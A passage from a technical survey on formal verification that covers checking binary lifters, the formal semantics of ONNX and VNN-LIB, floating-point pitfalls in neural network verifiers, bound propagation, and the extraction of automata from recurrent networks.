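A lifter can translate every instruction correctly and still produce a wrong program, for example by putting two instructions in the wrong order. Using a solver to check that a whole function and its translation are equivalent usually takes too much computation, and no algorithm can decide the question for every function. Dasgupta and colleagues instead wrote a second, very simple lifter that joins together the instruction translations they had already checked. They applied the same 17 LLVM passes, most of them optimisations, to both versions of each function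 to remove superficial differences, then compared the graphs that show which instruction uses which result. If the graphs have the same shape and the same operations, the functions are equivalent.

This worked for 2,189 of 2,348 functions from an LLVM benchmark suite. The researchers inspected the other 159 by hand and found no errors. An automatic search for a better choice and order of passes raised the number of successful proofs to 2,254, or 96%. These proofs assume that the simple lifter and the LLVM passes are correct.

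The whole-program check found no bug in McSema that the instruction check had missed. To test the whole-program check, the researchers planted errors, including instructions in the wrong order and numbers mistaken for addresses, and it caught all of them. They take the absence of new bugs as evidence that most of the difficulty of lifting is in the individual instructions. That is plausible for compiler-generated code, since combining instructions wrongly would break almost every program and somebody would notice, whereas a mistake in `xadd` can go unnoticed for years.

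### Using the specification directly

If a formal specification exists, it's natural to ask why anyone should write templates by hand and check them afterwards. Tempel and colleagues built a symbolic execution engine, BinSym, that has no separate lifter. It uses LibRISCV, an executable specification of RISC-V written in the programming language Haskell. For unsigned division, the specification amounts to:

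```
if rs2 = 0 then rd := FFFFFFFF (hexadecimal)
           else rd := rs1 udiv rs2
```

BinSym only has to translate the small operations from which LibRISCV builds its instructions, such as "write this register" or "add", into expressions for an SMT solver. The engine is about 1,000 lines of code. To add a custom instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, Tempel and colleagues wrote seven lines for its encoding and seven for its meaning, and didn't need to change the engine.

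The division rule also shows why the exact meaning matters. For example, a C function might divide a whole number `x` by another, `y`, and report a failure if the quotient is larger than `x`. On RISC-V, it reports a failure for `y = 0` and almost any `x`, because the processor returns the largest 32-bit number instead of stopping. No other value of `y` can cause this failure.

Tempel and colleagues compared BinSym with three other engines on five programs, each small enough to explore completely. BinSym, BINSEC and SymEx-VP found the same number of paths in all five. angr found only 125 of 6,250 paths in a program that encodes data as text, and 8,194 of 8,240 in a parser for web addresses. It missed paths because its hand-written RISC-V lifter contained five previously unknown bugs, which angr's developers have since fixed.

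One of these bugs affected shifts by a constant. RISC-V stores the constant in five bits, so 31 is 11111, which angr read as the signed number -1. Tempel and colleagues give a short function that computes `x << 31`, which moves the lowest bit to the top and fills the rest with zeros, so every odd `x` gives the same result. angr wrongly reported that `x = 1` doesn't give this result, and it missed other values that do. An analyst would have got a false alarm and also missed a real bug.

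BINSEC, which uses a conventional lifter, found every path and ran faster than BinSym, so a hand-written lifter can be good enough. BinSym leaves less room for error, but its translation into solver expressions has not been proved correct. It also relies on LibRISCV, which is a different specification from the official Sail model, so any error in LibRISCV would carry over to BinSym.

### Proofs about lifted programs

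Even with the right meaning for each instruction, a lifter may be unable to determine what a program does, because it may lack information about the state in which an instruction runs. *Formally Verified Lifting of C-Compiled x86-64 Binaries* (Verbeek, Bockenek and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a program writes a jump target to the address in `edi`, writes 1 to the address in `esi`, and then jumps to whatever is stored at the address in `edi`. The jump goes to the intended target unless `edi` and `esi` hold the same address, in which case the second write replaces the target and the program jumps to address 1.

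Their lifter covers both cases. It outputs a graph in which each node carries a statement about the registers and memory, and each edge is an instruction. Each edge is also a claim, known as a Hoare triple, that if the statement at the start holds and the instruction runs, one of the statements that can follow will hold. The graph is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every path the program can take and possibly some that it can't. A proof that something never happens in the graph therefore also shows that it never happens in the program.

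Verbeek and colleagues applied the method to Xen, a hypervisor (software that lets several operating systems share one machine), and lifted 399,771 instructions. They proved on paper that their algorithm is sound. They can also export the graph to Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust the lifter's code. Each instruction generally becomes its own theorem, so the proofs can run in parallel.

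They did this last step only for some standard Unix tools, such as `gzip` and `tar`. They didn't do it for Xen because some of its instructions had no formal semantics available in Isabelle. All the results assume that the semantics of each instruction is sound, that the code has a single thread, and that external functions don't modify the caller's local data. When the lifter can't prove the properties it needs, it rejects the function or marks the places where the result may be unsound.

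Proofs about lifted code also depend on the meaning of the IR. The manual for BIL, BAP's IR, gave its semantics on paper. In *IsaBIL*, Griffin, Dongol and Raad (2025) formalized all of it in Isabelle/HOL and found several inconsistencies in the official documentation. They then proved properties of lifted programs, including that a function in the cURL library can free the same memory twice, a known security vulnerability.

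This is slow work. IsaBIL's 11 main examples total 273 lines of C and 1,415 lines of BIL, and needed 3,266 lines of Isabelle. IsaBIL also relies on BAP's translation being correct. If that translation pushes 255 where the processor pushes -1, Isabelle will accept a proof about the wrong program.

### Lifting with language models

Most of these checks depend on translating one instruction at a time, which ATLAS, the system of cooperating AI agents from the previous section, does not do. The method of Dasgupta and colleagues works because McSema's output is almost identical to a chain of checked templates. A language model that writes a whole function in the style of a compiler may introduce new variables, merge operations and rebuild loops, so there is no template to check once and reuse. Each output needs its own proof of equivalence or its own tests, and tests can miss a single bad input,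 as they do for `bsf`.

Such IR may still be useful to an analyst who wants to understand a program and can check the important parts, but it's a weak basis for claiming that a bug is absent. The specifications would still apply, since the machine code has the same meaning however it is translated, and a solver could compare short pieces of machine code with their IR. Doing this for long functions with loops requires the heavy computation that Dasgupta and colleagues were trying to avoid.

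### Deciding which version is wrong

All the bugs above count as bugs because the lifter can be compared with something outside it. When BAP and PyVEX disagreed about `push 0xff`, Kim and colleagues could look up the answer in the manual. Intel corrected the manual when it disagreed with the processor about `vpsravd`. Dasgupta points out that if the only semantics of a machine language is its translation into an IR, one can't state what would make the translation correct.

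The manual also shows which differences between lifters are harmless. Remill and Radare2 treat the parity flag after `andn` differently, but both comply with the manual because it allows either behaviour. Kim and colleagues therefore left undefined results out of their comparison. Without the manual, they could not have distinguished this difference from the one about `push`.

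## Do the operations of a neural network have a formal semantics?

For a network, the counterpart of a processor's manual would be a definition of every operator in its graph. Such mathematical definitions exist. Over the real numbers, matrix multiplication, ReLU, softmax, attention and layer normalisation each give exactly one result for every input. The meaning of the operators in a network file is less settled, as is the effect of replacing real numbers with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits.

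### How ONNX describes its operators

Most verification tools read networks in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that PyTorch, TensorFlow and other machine learning frameworks support. An ONNX file stores a network as a graph whose nodes are operators and whose edges carry tensors. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), a paper about a tool for specifying and verifying machine learning models, reports 193 operators in the standard.

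The ONNX project calls one of its documents the "normative specification of the semantics of ONNX", but it is written in prose, like Intel's manual. Some of the operator descriptions are very short. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that in September 2024 the whole description of convolution was one sentence, which said that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

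A convolution slides a short list of weights, the filter, along the input and takes a dot product at each position. For the input (1, 2, 3) and the filter (1, 0), this gives (1, 2). In most of mathematics, convolution reverses the filter first, which gives (2, 3). Machine learning frameworks don't reverse it, but the description above fits both versions. For details of other operators, the ONNX documentation refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow, so the behaviour of those programs defines part of the standard.

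*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), on machine learning in aircraft, describes ONNX as having a mathematical semantics that sometimes lacks critical details. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, write that ONNX has no formal semantics. Both can be true, because a description can contain mathematics and still leave some cases unspecified.

Filling the gaps is not hard in principle. In one dimension, a formula for convolution takes one line:

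```
y_i = Σ_k w_k x_(s·i + k - p)
```

Here `w` is the filter, `s` is the number of places it moves at each step, `p` is the number of zeros added in front of the input, and entries of `x` outside the input count as 0. The work is to do this for every operator, with all its options and number types, and to keep up as ONNX changes.

A working group formed in 2024, now known as SONNX (Safe ONNX), is defining a formal semantics for a subset of ONNX meant for safety-critical systems. Roy and colleagues note that it had announced no release date as of 2026. Some of its work is public, though. According to *Dependable AI*, an announcement by participating company Critical Software, conferences accepted two papers in 2026, one with a formal semantics for operators and one for graphs. Airbus, Thales and several research institutes also take part.

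The code for the first paper, SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, specifies each operator twice in the verification language Why3, once as mathematics and once as a program that works on arrays in memory. A proof connects the two, and Why3 then generates C code from the program. Engineers can compare a faster implementation with this C code, much as Kim and colleagues compared lifters, except that here one side is backed by a proof. The example network in the repository is a logistic regression, which is far simpler than most networks in use.

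### Asking precise questions without a precise format

The gaps in ONNX also affect VNN-LIB, the language used to state what a verifier should prove about a network. A VNN-LIB query refers to a network in a separate ONNX file, so its meaning depends on what ONNX means. SMT-LIB, the notation used earlier for the constraints on `eax`, doesn't have this problem because each query contains everything the solver needs. The first version of VNN-LIB also had no formal grammar, and solvers accepted incompatible variants of it.

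Roy and colleagues solve this by making the model format a parameter of the language. They call the parameter a network theory and write it as Ψ. It has to supply:

- the types of numbers, such as 32-bit floats, and the set of values each type stands for;
- the tensors and the models, with a way to refer to the output of any node;
- rules for deciding whether a model has the declared input and output types;
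- a function that maps each model `m` to the mathematical function it computes, written ⟦m⟧;
- the meaning of comparisons and arithmetic on tensors.

Everything else in VNN-LIB 2.0 has a definition in terms of Ψ. For a query about a single network, the definition amounts to this:

```
⟦query⟧(m)  =  there is an input X such that every assertion
               holds for X and Y = ⟦m⟧(X)
```

A query therefore describes a counterexample. Suppose we want to prove that the following small network never outputs more than 1:

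```
f(x) = ReLU(x) - 2 ReLU(x - 1)
```

Without VNN-LIB's brackets and tensor shapes, the query would be:

```
network f:   input X : real,   output Y : real
assert       Y > 1
```

The property is false if a solver finds an X that satisfies the assertion, and true if the solver shows that no such X exists.

Users who declare the type `real` let the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers, and accept that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. They can instead declare the type the network actually uses, such as `float32`, which requires the solver to respect floating-point arithmetic. Many solvers already treated networks as functions on real numbers, but version 1.0 gave users no way to state which numbers they meant.

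Roy and colleagues formalised the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, which rules out inconsistencies between VNN-LIB's own rules. The formalisation doesn't define what an ONNX convolution does, so someone still has to write a Ψ for each version of ONNX, and a solver's proof is only as reliable as the solver's agreement with that Ψ. Keeping Ψ separate is still useful because VNN-LIB doesn't have to change whenever ONNX does. The standard is already in use. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that every benchmark in the competition's regular track came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, although tools fell back to version 1.0 when they met a construct they didn't support.

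### One graph with several meanings

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, write down operator definitions directly. Their system, TorchLean, is a library for Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. It turns a network into a graph in which each node computes one value from values computed earlier. If node `j` has the operator `τ_j`, and `α` is the kind of number the network works with, the graph `G` denotes this function:

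```
v_0 = x
v_j = ⟦τ_j⟧_α (v_a, v_b, ...)      with a, b, ... < j,  for j = 1, ..., n
⟦G⟧_α (x) = v_n
```

The weights are additional inputs or constants. Each node uses only earlier values, so evaluation always ends, and it gives exactly one result if each operator has a single definition. Operators compose as instructions do in lifted machine code, but more simply, because the graph has no loops or computed jumps and the boundaries between operators are explicit.

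For the small network `f`, the graph is:

```
v_1 = ReLU(v_0)
v_2 = v_0 - 1
v_3 = ReLU(v_2)
v_4 = 2 · v_3
v_5 = v_1 - v_4
```

The subscript `α` matters because the same graph can have several meanings. The table shows `f` evaluated at 2^25 (33,554,432), first with real numbers and then with 32-bit floats. Each entry in the last column is an interval that contains the value for every input from 0 to 2.

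| Value | Real numbers, x = 2^25 | 32-bit floats, x = 2^25 | Intervals, x from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `v_1` | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 | 0 to 2 |
| `v_2` | 33,554,431 | 33,554,432 | −1 to 1 |
| `v_3` | 33,554,431 | 33,554,432 | 0 to 1 |
| `v_4` | 67,108,862 | 67,108,864 | 0 to 2 |
| `v_5` | −33,554,430 | −33,554,432 | −2 to 2 |

The floating-point column goes wrong at `v_2`. A 32-bit float has 24 significant binary digits, so between 2^24 and 2^25 it can represent only even numbers, and the computer rounds 33,554,431 up. The interval column is correct but loose. It shows that `f` lies between −2 and 2 for these inputs, while the true range of `f` is 0 to 1.

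TorchLean defines all of these readings. Its bit-level model of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic covers special values such as infinities. George and colleagues proved that, for the core operations, this model agrees with a simpler one that computes each exact real result and then rounds it, as long as no infinities or invalid results occur. They also define masked attention and several other layers of modern language models as mathematical operators.

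The proofs are about the graph in Lean, but a network normally runs on a graphics processor (GPU), using code that nobody has verified in this way. George and colleagues explicitly assume that the GPU's computation agrees with the Lean graph. BinSym's answers similarly depend on how well its executable specification matches the real processor.

### Why the number system matters

The difference of 2 in the table is tiny compared with the result. But rounding can also remove a quantity completely. In 32-bit floats:

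```
(1 + 10^8) - 10^8  =  0
1 + (10^8 - 10^8)  =  1
```

Near 10^8, neighbouring 32-bit floats are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing. Both lines equal 1 in real arithmetic, and also in 64-bit floats, where neighbouring values are much closer together.

This matters because each entry of a matrix product is a sum, often of hundreds or thousands of terms, and the formula for matrix multiplication doesn't specify the order of addition. The order doesn't affect a sum of real numbers. The IEEE standard for floating-point arithmetic defines the result of each addition, so a floating-point sum has an exact meaning once the order is fixed. In practice, the order depends on the software library, the hardware and how many inputs the network processes at once, and a GPU may add the terms in a different order on each run.

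Verifiers have mostly proved theorems about the real-valued network, usually that it is robust. An image classifier is robust around an image if it assigns the same class to every image that differs from it by at most a small amount per pixel. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make such a proof wrong in practice. They trained two small networks, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR10), and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier meant to either prove robustness or find a counterexample.

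Jia and Rinard started from an image for which MIPVerify had proved robustness and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded. Then they used the verifier to find a permitted variation of this image that the network almost misclassified. Finally, they made random changes of at most two ten-millionths to the pixels, up to 1,000 times, and kept those that brought the network closer to an error. They did this for 32 images from each dataset and five implementations of convolution in PyTorch.

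In 82 of the 320 cases, researchers found an image that MIPVerify had proved could not exist. Every implementation failed at least once. The worst, a fast GPU method known to have larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases. A counterexample for one implementation was often not one for another, so whether a network is robust depends on the implementation.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports a similar attack that worked on unaltered test images, which addresses the possible objection that the darkened images were chosen to be borderline cases. Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, a verifier that calculates conservative bounds on the output and sometimes cannot reach a conclusion. It could not prove robustness for any of the darkened digits, so it did not wrongly certify any of them. They then built a network with weights chosen to cause an error, and CROWN wrongly certified it.

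In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) deliberately built networks whose behaviour depends on how their arithmetic is carried out. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. The paper distinguishes soundness for the real-valued network from soundness for the deployed one, which runs in a particular precision and order. Its simplest example is a neuron that computes `2^24 + 1 - 2^24` from left to right, which gives 0 in 32-bit floats and 1 in 64-bit floats. They connected this neuron to a digit classifier so that its output determines whether the classifier behaves normally. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in the other.

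Other traps depend on the order of addition. In the hardest one, a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2^24, then subtracts 2^24. In this order the result is 512, but if 2^24 comes first, the ones are lost to rounding and the result is 0. Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on their networks, and none detected the precision trap or the hardest order trap. Missing the order trap is less alarming, since none of the eight combinations of software and hardware they tested triggered it. They argue that a verifier should still find it, because it is very hard to work out which orders a complex system might use.

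Real-valued proofs are still useful despite these attacks. An attacker who can only choose the input has to find a case close to the decision boundary, and only someone who controls the weights can set the traps. For an ordinary network, a proof that leaves a margin much larger than the rounding error is good evidence. A guarantee also requires a proven limit on the rounding error, and Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a slightly larger region and hoping that it covers the error.

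A formal semantics can handle rounding in several ways. It can specify the precision, rounding and order of operations exactly, and Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are then sound for the deployed network if the verifier follows the same order. It can also return a set of results. Szász and colleagues define the output of a nondeterministic system as the set of all outputs with nonzero probability, which is close to the x86 rule that allows any value for an undefined flag. This definition is exact, but proving a property for every order takes a lot of computation, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. A third way is to round weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that the small errors vanish. The resulting network is much closer to the integer programs that lifters handle well.

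When one tool in the verification competition claims a proof and another returns a counterexample, the network has to be run to check the counterexample. Since 2026, Ladner and colleagues have done this on the CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for executing ONNX files. A counterexample that satisfies the conditions only up to a tolerance of 10^-4 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence that another tool's proof is wrong. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but still dependent on the implementation. In those cases ONNX Runtime serves as the reference, as the processor manual does for machine code.

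### Running a network on an unknown

Once the operators and the number system have fixed meanings, the method that worked on the three machine instructions also works on a network. ReLU is a branch: `if z > 0 then z else 0`. A ReLU is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. To execute `f` symbolically, we start with an unknown real number `x` and follow both possibilities at each of the two ReLUs, which gives four paths:

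| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Path constraint | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x > 1 | x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x |
| active | inactive | 0 < x ≤ 1 | x |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0 and x > 1 | none, impossible |
| inactive | inactive | x ≤ 0 | 0 |

A solver discards the third path because no number is both at most 0 and greater than 1. On the other paths, the output is a linear expression. `2 - x` is less than 1 when `x > 1`, `x` is at most 1 when `x ≤ 1`, and 0 is less than 1. So `f` does not exceed 1 for any real input, and the earlier query has no solution.

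This proves the claim only for real numbers, so 32-bit floats need an extra argument. At or below 0, both ReLUs still return 0, and between 0 and 1 the output is still `x`. From 1 to 2, the computer can represent `x - 1`, its double and `2 - x` exactly, so nothing changes. Above 2, `x - 1` is greater than `x/2`. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the rounded difference is at least `x/2`, its double is at least `x`, and the result is at most 0. The bound therefore holds for every finite 32-bit input. It fails in a sense for infinity, because infinity minus infinity gives "not a number", for which the comparison "at most 1" is false. A precise specification has to say whether infinity is a permitted input.

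### Why larger networks are hard to verify

With `n` ReLUs there are 2^n combinations of active and inactive neurons. Szász and colleagues used a small digit classifier, with two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 neurons, but even this has several thousand ReLUs and more than 10^1000 combinations. Most combinations are impossible, like the third path above, and many neurons stay active or stay inactive throughout the small region around one image. Verifiers use this to reduce the number of cases, but the number remaining can still grow exponentially.

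Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that Szász and colleagues cite from the 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues that introduced the verifier Reluplex. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The function `f` helps to show why. For `a` between 0 and 1, `f(2a)` is 0 only if `a` is exactly 0 or exactly 1, so a verification query can force the inputs of a network to be bits. For bits, the expression

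```
1 - ReLU(1 - a - b - c)
```

is 1 if at least one of `a`, `b` and `c` is 1, and 0 otherwise. Writing `1 - a` instead of `a` turns "true" into "false". A network can therefore add up how many conditions such as "a or not b or c" an input satisfies, and a query can ask whether some input satisfies all of them. Deciding this is the Boolean satisfiability problem, a standard example of an NP-complete problem. A fast verifier for every ReLU network would solve it as well. This is a statement about the worst case, so it leaves open how difficult a typical trained network is.

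Many verifiers use bound propagation to avoid most of the case distinctions. They calculate a range for every value in the graph, starting from the range of the inputs. The interval column of the table above did this for `f` and only showed that its output is at most 2. Intervals are loose because they don't record how values depend on each other. For example, `v_1` can be 2 and `v_4` can be 0, but never for the same `x`.

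Linear bounds keep more of this information. Instead of two numbers, they bound each value from above and below by linear functions of the input. For inputs from 0 to 2, the first ReLU is just `x`. The input of the second, `z = x - 1`, can be positive or negative, but ReLU(z) is always at least `λz` for any fixed `λ` between 0 and 1. So:

```
f(x)  =  x - 2 ReLU(x - 1)  ≤  x - 2λ(x - 1)
```

With `λ = 0` or `λ = 1`, this shows that `f` is at most 2, which is no better than the interval bound. With `λ = 1/2`, the right-hand side is exactly 1 for every `x`, which completes the proof without splitting it into cases. In larger networks, usually no choice of `λ` is perfect. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good values by gradient ascent (small steps in the direction that improves the bound). If the bound is still too loose, it splits the problem into cases, for example one where a neuron is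 active and one where it is inactive, and bounds each separately. Splitting only where the bounds fail leaves far fewer cases than following every path.

Bound propagation only makes true claims if the rule for each operator is correct. George and colleagues state the condition for a single operator `τ`. If each input `x_i` lies in the set described by a bound `a_i`, then the true output must lie in the set described by the calculated bound:

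```
x_i ∈ γ(a_i) for all i   ⟹   ⟦τ⟧(x_1, ..., x_k) ∈ γ(τ̂(a_1, ..., a_k))
```

`γ` maps a bound to the set of values it allows, and `τ̂` is the rule that calculates new bounds. Proving the statement for every operator also proves it for every graph built from them, by going through the nodes in order. Checking a lifter's templates one at a time was worthwhile for the same reason. The operators must have a definition, because `⟦τ⟧` appears in the statement.

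Tighter bounds let Lean check more robustness proofs. On 30 problems with an MNIST network, it checked none with interval bounds and 6 with linear bounds. A stronger bounding method running outside Lean reported success on 13, but George and colleagues don't accept its results as theorems until Lean has replayed them. Lean's own replay used fast floating-point arithmetic that its proof checker can't verify, so even the 6 depend on an assumption about the hardware.

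The annual competition gives an idea of the scale specialised tools have reached. In 2026, eleven teams submitted tools, and α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. The benchmarks that teams entered included a controller for avoiding collisions between aircraft, a vision transformer, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The number of weights is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a network with many weights can have few neurons that change state across the permitted inputs.

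All of this is far below the size of current language models. The largest GPU the organisers offered had 24 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3, with the dimensions given earlier, has about 175 billion weights, which alone take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Some teams handle larger networks by giving up certainty. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool NNV included a statistical method that scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

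The proofs that do succeed don't require knowing what any hidden neuron has learned to respond to. The aircraft controller, ACAS Xu, takes five measurements of the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft and chooses one of five pieces of advice. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one of the nine properties its engineers wrote down: if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. The engineers could state this using only the inputs and outputs. To prove it, a verifier needs the weights and the definitions of the operators.

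## How are programs extracted from recurrent networks?

Program extraction aims to describe everything a network does, whereas a verifier can prove only properties that somebody has specified. Researchers first tried extraction on recurrent networks because these resemble a simple kind of program, the finite state machine. A finite state machine has a finite number of states and reads symbols one at a time. A table gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. If a recurrent network's hidden states fall into a few groups whose members behave alike, extraction means finding the groups, treating each as one state, and filling in the table.

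Much of the work concerns the deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a finite state machine that accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. A regular language is the set of strings that some DFA accepts, such as the bit strings with an odd number of ones. The strings of balanced parentheses are not a regular language, because parentheses can nest to any depth and a DFA with a fixed number of states can only track a limited depth.

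There is also a theoretical reason to expect such groups. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) cites Casey's 1996 proof that a recurrent network which robustly learns a regular language must organise its hidden states to match the language's automaton. The robustness condition matters because networks with perfect test scores often have not learned the language.

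### Dividing up the hidden states

In 1996, Omlin and Giles extracted automata by dividing the range of each entry of the hidden state into `q` equal intervals, which splits the space of hidden states into boxes. Starting from the box that contains the initial hidden state, they fed the network each possible symbol, noted which box the new hidden state fell in, and repeated this from every new box. Each box they reached became a state of the automaton.

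For the parity network from the first section, cutting both entries at 0.5 gives four boxes, and the network reaches three of them:

| Hidden state | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Number of ones so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,1) | even |
| (0,1) | (1,0) | (0,0) | odd |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (0,0) | odd |

The last two rows are identical apart from their names, so a standard algorithm merges them, which leaves the two-state machine "even" and "odd".

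This result is exact because the network produces only three vectors. As *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) points out, if two sequences lead to the same vector, the network must treat every continuation of them the same way. In most trained networks, the vectors in a box are close but not identical. The method follows only one vector per box, and the next symbol may send the others to a different box.

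The number of boxes is a bigger problem. If `q` is 2, the 8 hidden values that Omlin and Giles used give 256 boxes, but 50 hidden values give 2^50, about a quadrillion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried the method on networks with at least 50 hidden values. None of the runs produced a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had over 60,000 states. They usually agreed with the network on more than 99% of the strings they covered, but this may be only because nearly every vector was in its own box.

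Other researchers grouped the vectors with clustering algorithms such as k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of `k` centres. Clustering produces fewer states, but researchers have to choose `k` in advance. Neither approach can detect and repair a division that is too coarse.

### Using the network as a teacher

Weiss and colleagues avoided fixing the division in advance by using L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm. L* learns an unknown regular language from a teacher, which is anything that can answer two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query checks whether a given DFA is correct. If the DFA is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string that the DFA misclassifies.

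Suppose a network has learned to accept exactly the bit strings without two 1s in a row. L* starts with the empty string and its extensions 0 and 1. The network accepts all three, so L* cannot yet distinguish them, and its first hypothesis is a one-state DFA that accepts every string. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 11.

This shows that ε and 1 can't lead to the same state, because adding a 1 to ε gives an accepted string and adding a 1 to 1 gives a rejected one. L* therefore also records, for each string, whether the network accepts it with a 1 added at the end:

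| String | Accepted? | Accepted with a 1 added? |
|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | no |
| 10 | yes | yes |
| 11 | no | no |
| 110 | no | no |
| 111 | no | no |

Strings with the same pair of answers share a state, so the DFA has three states. The first means that the last symbol wasn't a 1, the second that it was, and the third that the string already contains 11. The table also supplies the transitions. For example, reading a 0 after the string 1 gives 10, which has the same answers as ε, so the DFA returns to its starting state. The second equivalence query finds no counterexample, and the algorithm stops after running the network on only 11 different strings.

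Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. For equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues built a second automaton from the hidden states, much as Omlin and Giles did, but starting with the whole state space as one region. They then explored both automata in parallel, looking for conflicts.

In the example, the strings 0 and 1 might land in the same region although the DFA from L* puts them in different states. Those states differ when a 1 follows, since the DFA accepts 01 and rejects 11, so Weiss and colleagues would run the network on both strings. If the network does the same, the region is too coarse and a classifier splits it in two. If the network accepts 11, then 11 is a counterexample to the DFA. To keep the process from stopping at a tiny automaton, they supplied one accepted and one rejected string at the start and made the first split much finer than the later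 ones.

The process ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. Agreement doesn't prove that either automaton matches the network. But every counterexample is a real disagreement with the network, and every state of the final DFA is there because actual strings required it.

On the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small regular languages, Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct DFA from each network in under two seconds. They also extracted DFAs from 54 networks trained on randomly generated regular languages, and 36 of these DFAs matched the target language exactly. For networks trained on balanced parentheses, every DFA was correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. The method reached depth 8, while searching random strings for counterexamples reached only depth 2 or 3.

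The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, Weiss and colleagues found that it wrongly accepted `25.net`. They could not extract a usable DFA from this network in 400 seconds, and an intermediate one with 134 states was hardly better than chance on the training strings. They suspect that no small DFA describes what the network learned. L* doesn't tolerate noise and becomes very slow when a network's behaviour is complicated.

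A faithful extraction has to reproduce such errors, just as a correct lifter reproduces the bugs in a program. But the resemblance to lifting is limited, because the states of the final DFA come from the network's outputs on strings, and the hidden states are used only to find counterexamples. The DFA therefore describes what the network computes, though the network may compute it in a quite different way.

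### Why equivalence can't always be decided

Weiss and colleagues suspected that comparing a network exactly with a DFA would be intractable. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for recurrent language models, which assign probabilities to strings. If the models use ReLU and exact arithmetic, no algorithm can decide for every model and every probabilistic automaton whether the two are equivalent.

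The proof uses the fact that these networks can simulate any Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A single hidden value can hold a stack of bits as the base-4 digits of a fraction. For example, the bits 1, 0, 1 become 1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64 = 17/64, and a longer stack needs more digits. The network also has a neuron that stays at 0 until the simulated computation halts and then becomes 1.

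At each step, this network either adds another letter `a` to its string or ends the string. While the halting neuron is 0, both options have probability 1/2. When it becomes 1, `a` has probability 2/3. A one-state automaton that always assigns 1/2 to each option is therefore equivalent to the network if and only if the computation never halts. An algorithm for deciding equivalence would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

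*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proved that equivalence between two such networks is undecidable. By contrast, an algorithm can check two deterministic weighted automata for equivalence in time polynomial in their number of states.

The proof depends on numbers with unlimited digits. A network on real hardware can reach only finitely many vectors, so it is a finite state machine, and equivalence is decidable in principle. This doesn't help much, since a hidden state of one hundred 32-bit numbers has up to 2^3200 possible values. Marzouk and de la Higuera also considered the weaker question of whether two models' probabilities differ by more than a given amount on any string up to a given length. They proved that this is NP-hard, even for networks with limited precision.

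Lifted programs have the same problem, but Dasgupta and colleagues could check the translation of each instruction once and reuse the results. No transition in a DFA extracted with L* is a translation of a particular weight or operator, so each new DFA needs its own comparison with the whole network.

### The TAYSIR competition

In spring 2023, the TAYSIR competition tested extraction methods on networks that the organisers had trained and published. According to Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *TAYSIR Competition*, one track had 11 networks that classify sequences and another had 10 that predict the next symbol. Some were trained on artificial languages and others on real data such as protein sequences, text and software. All were recurrent except one small transformer in each track.

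Participants could submit any kind of model. Half of the score depended on how well it agreed with the network, a quarter on its memory use, and a quarter on its speed. More than 40 teams registered, but only seven submitted a model.

The organisers left out networks that their own clustering method could already handle. On six of the remaining classifiers, which included the transformer and were all trained on artificial languages, the best entries had error rates at or close to zero. The clustering method was wrong about half the time.

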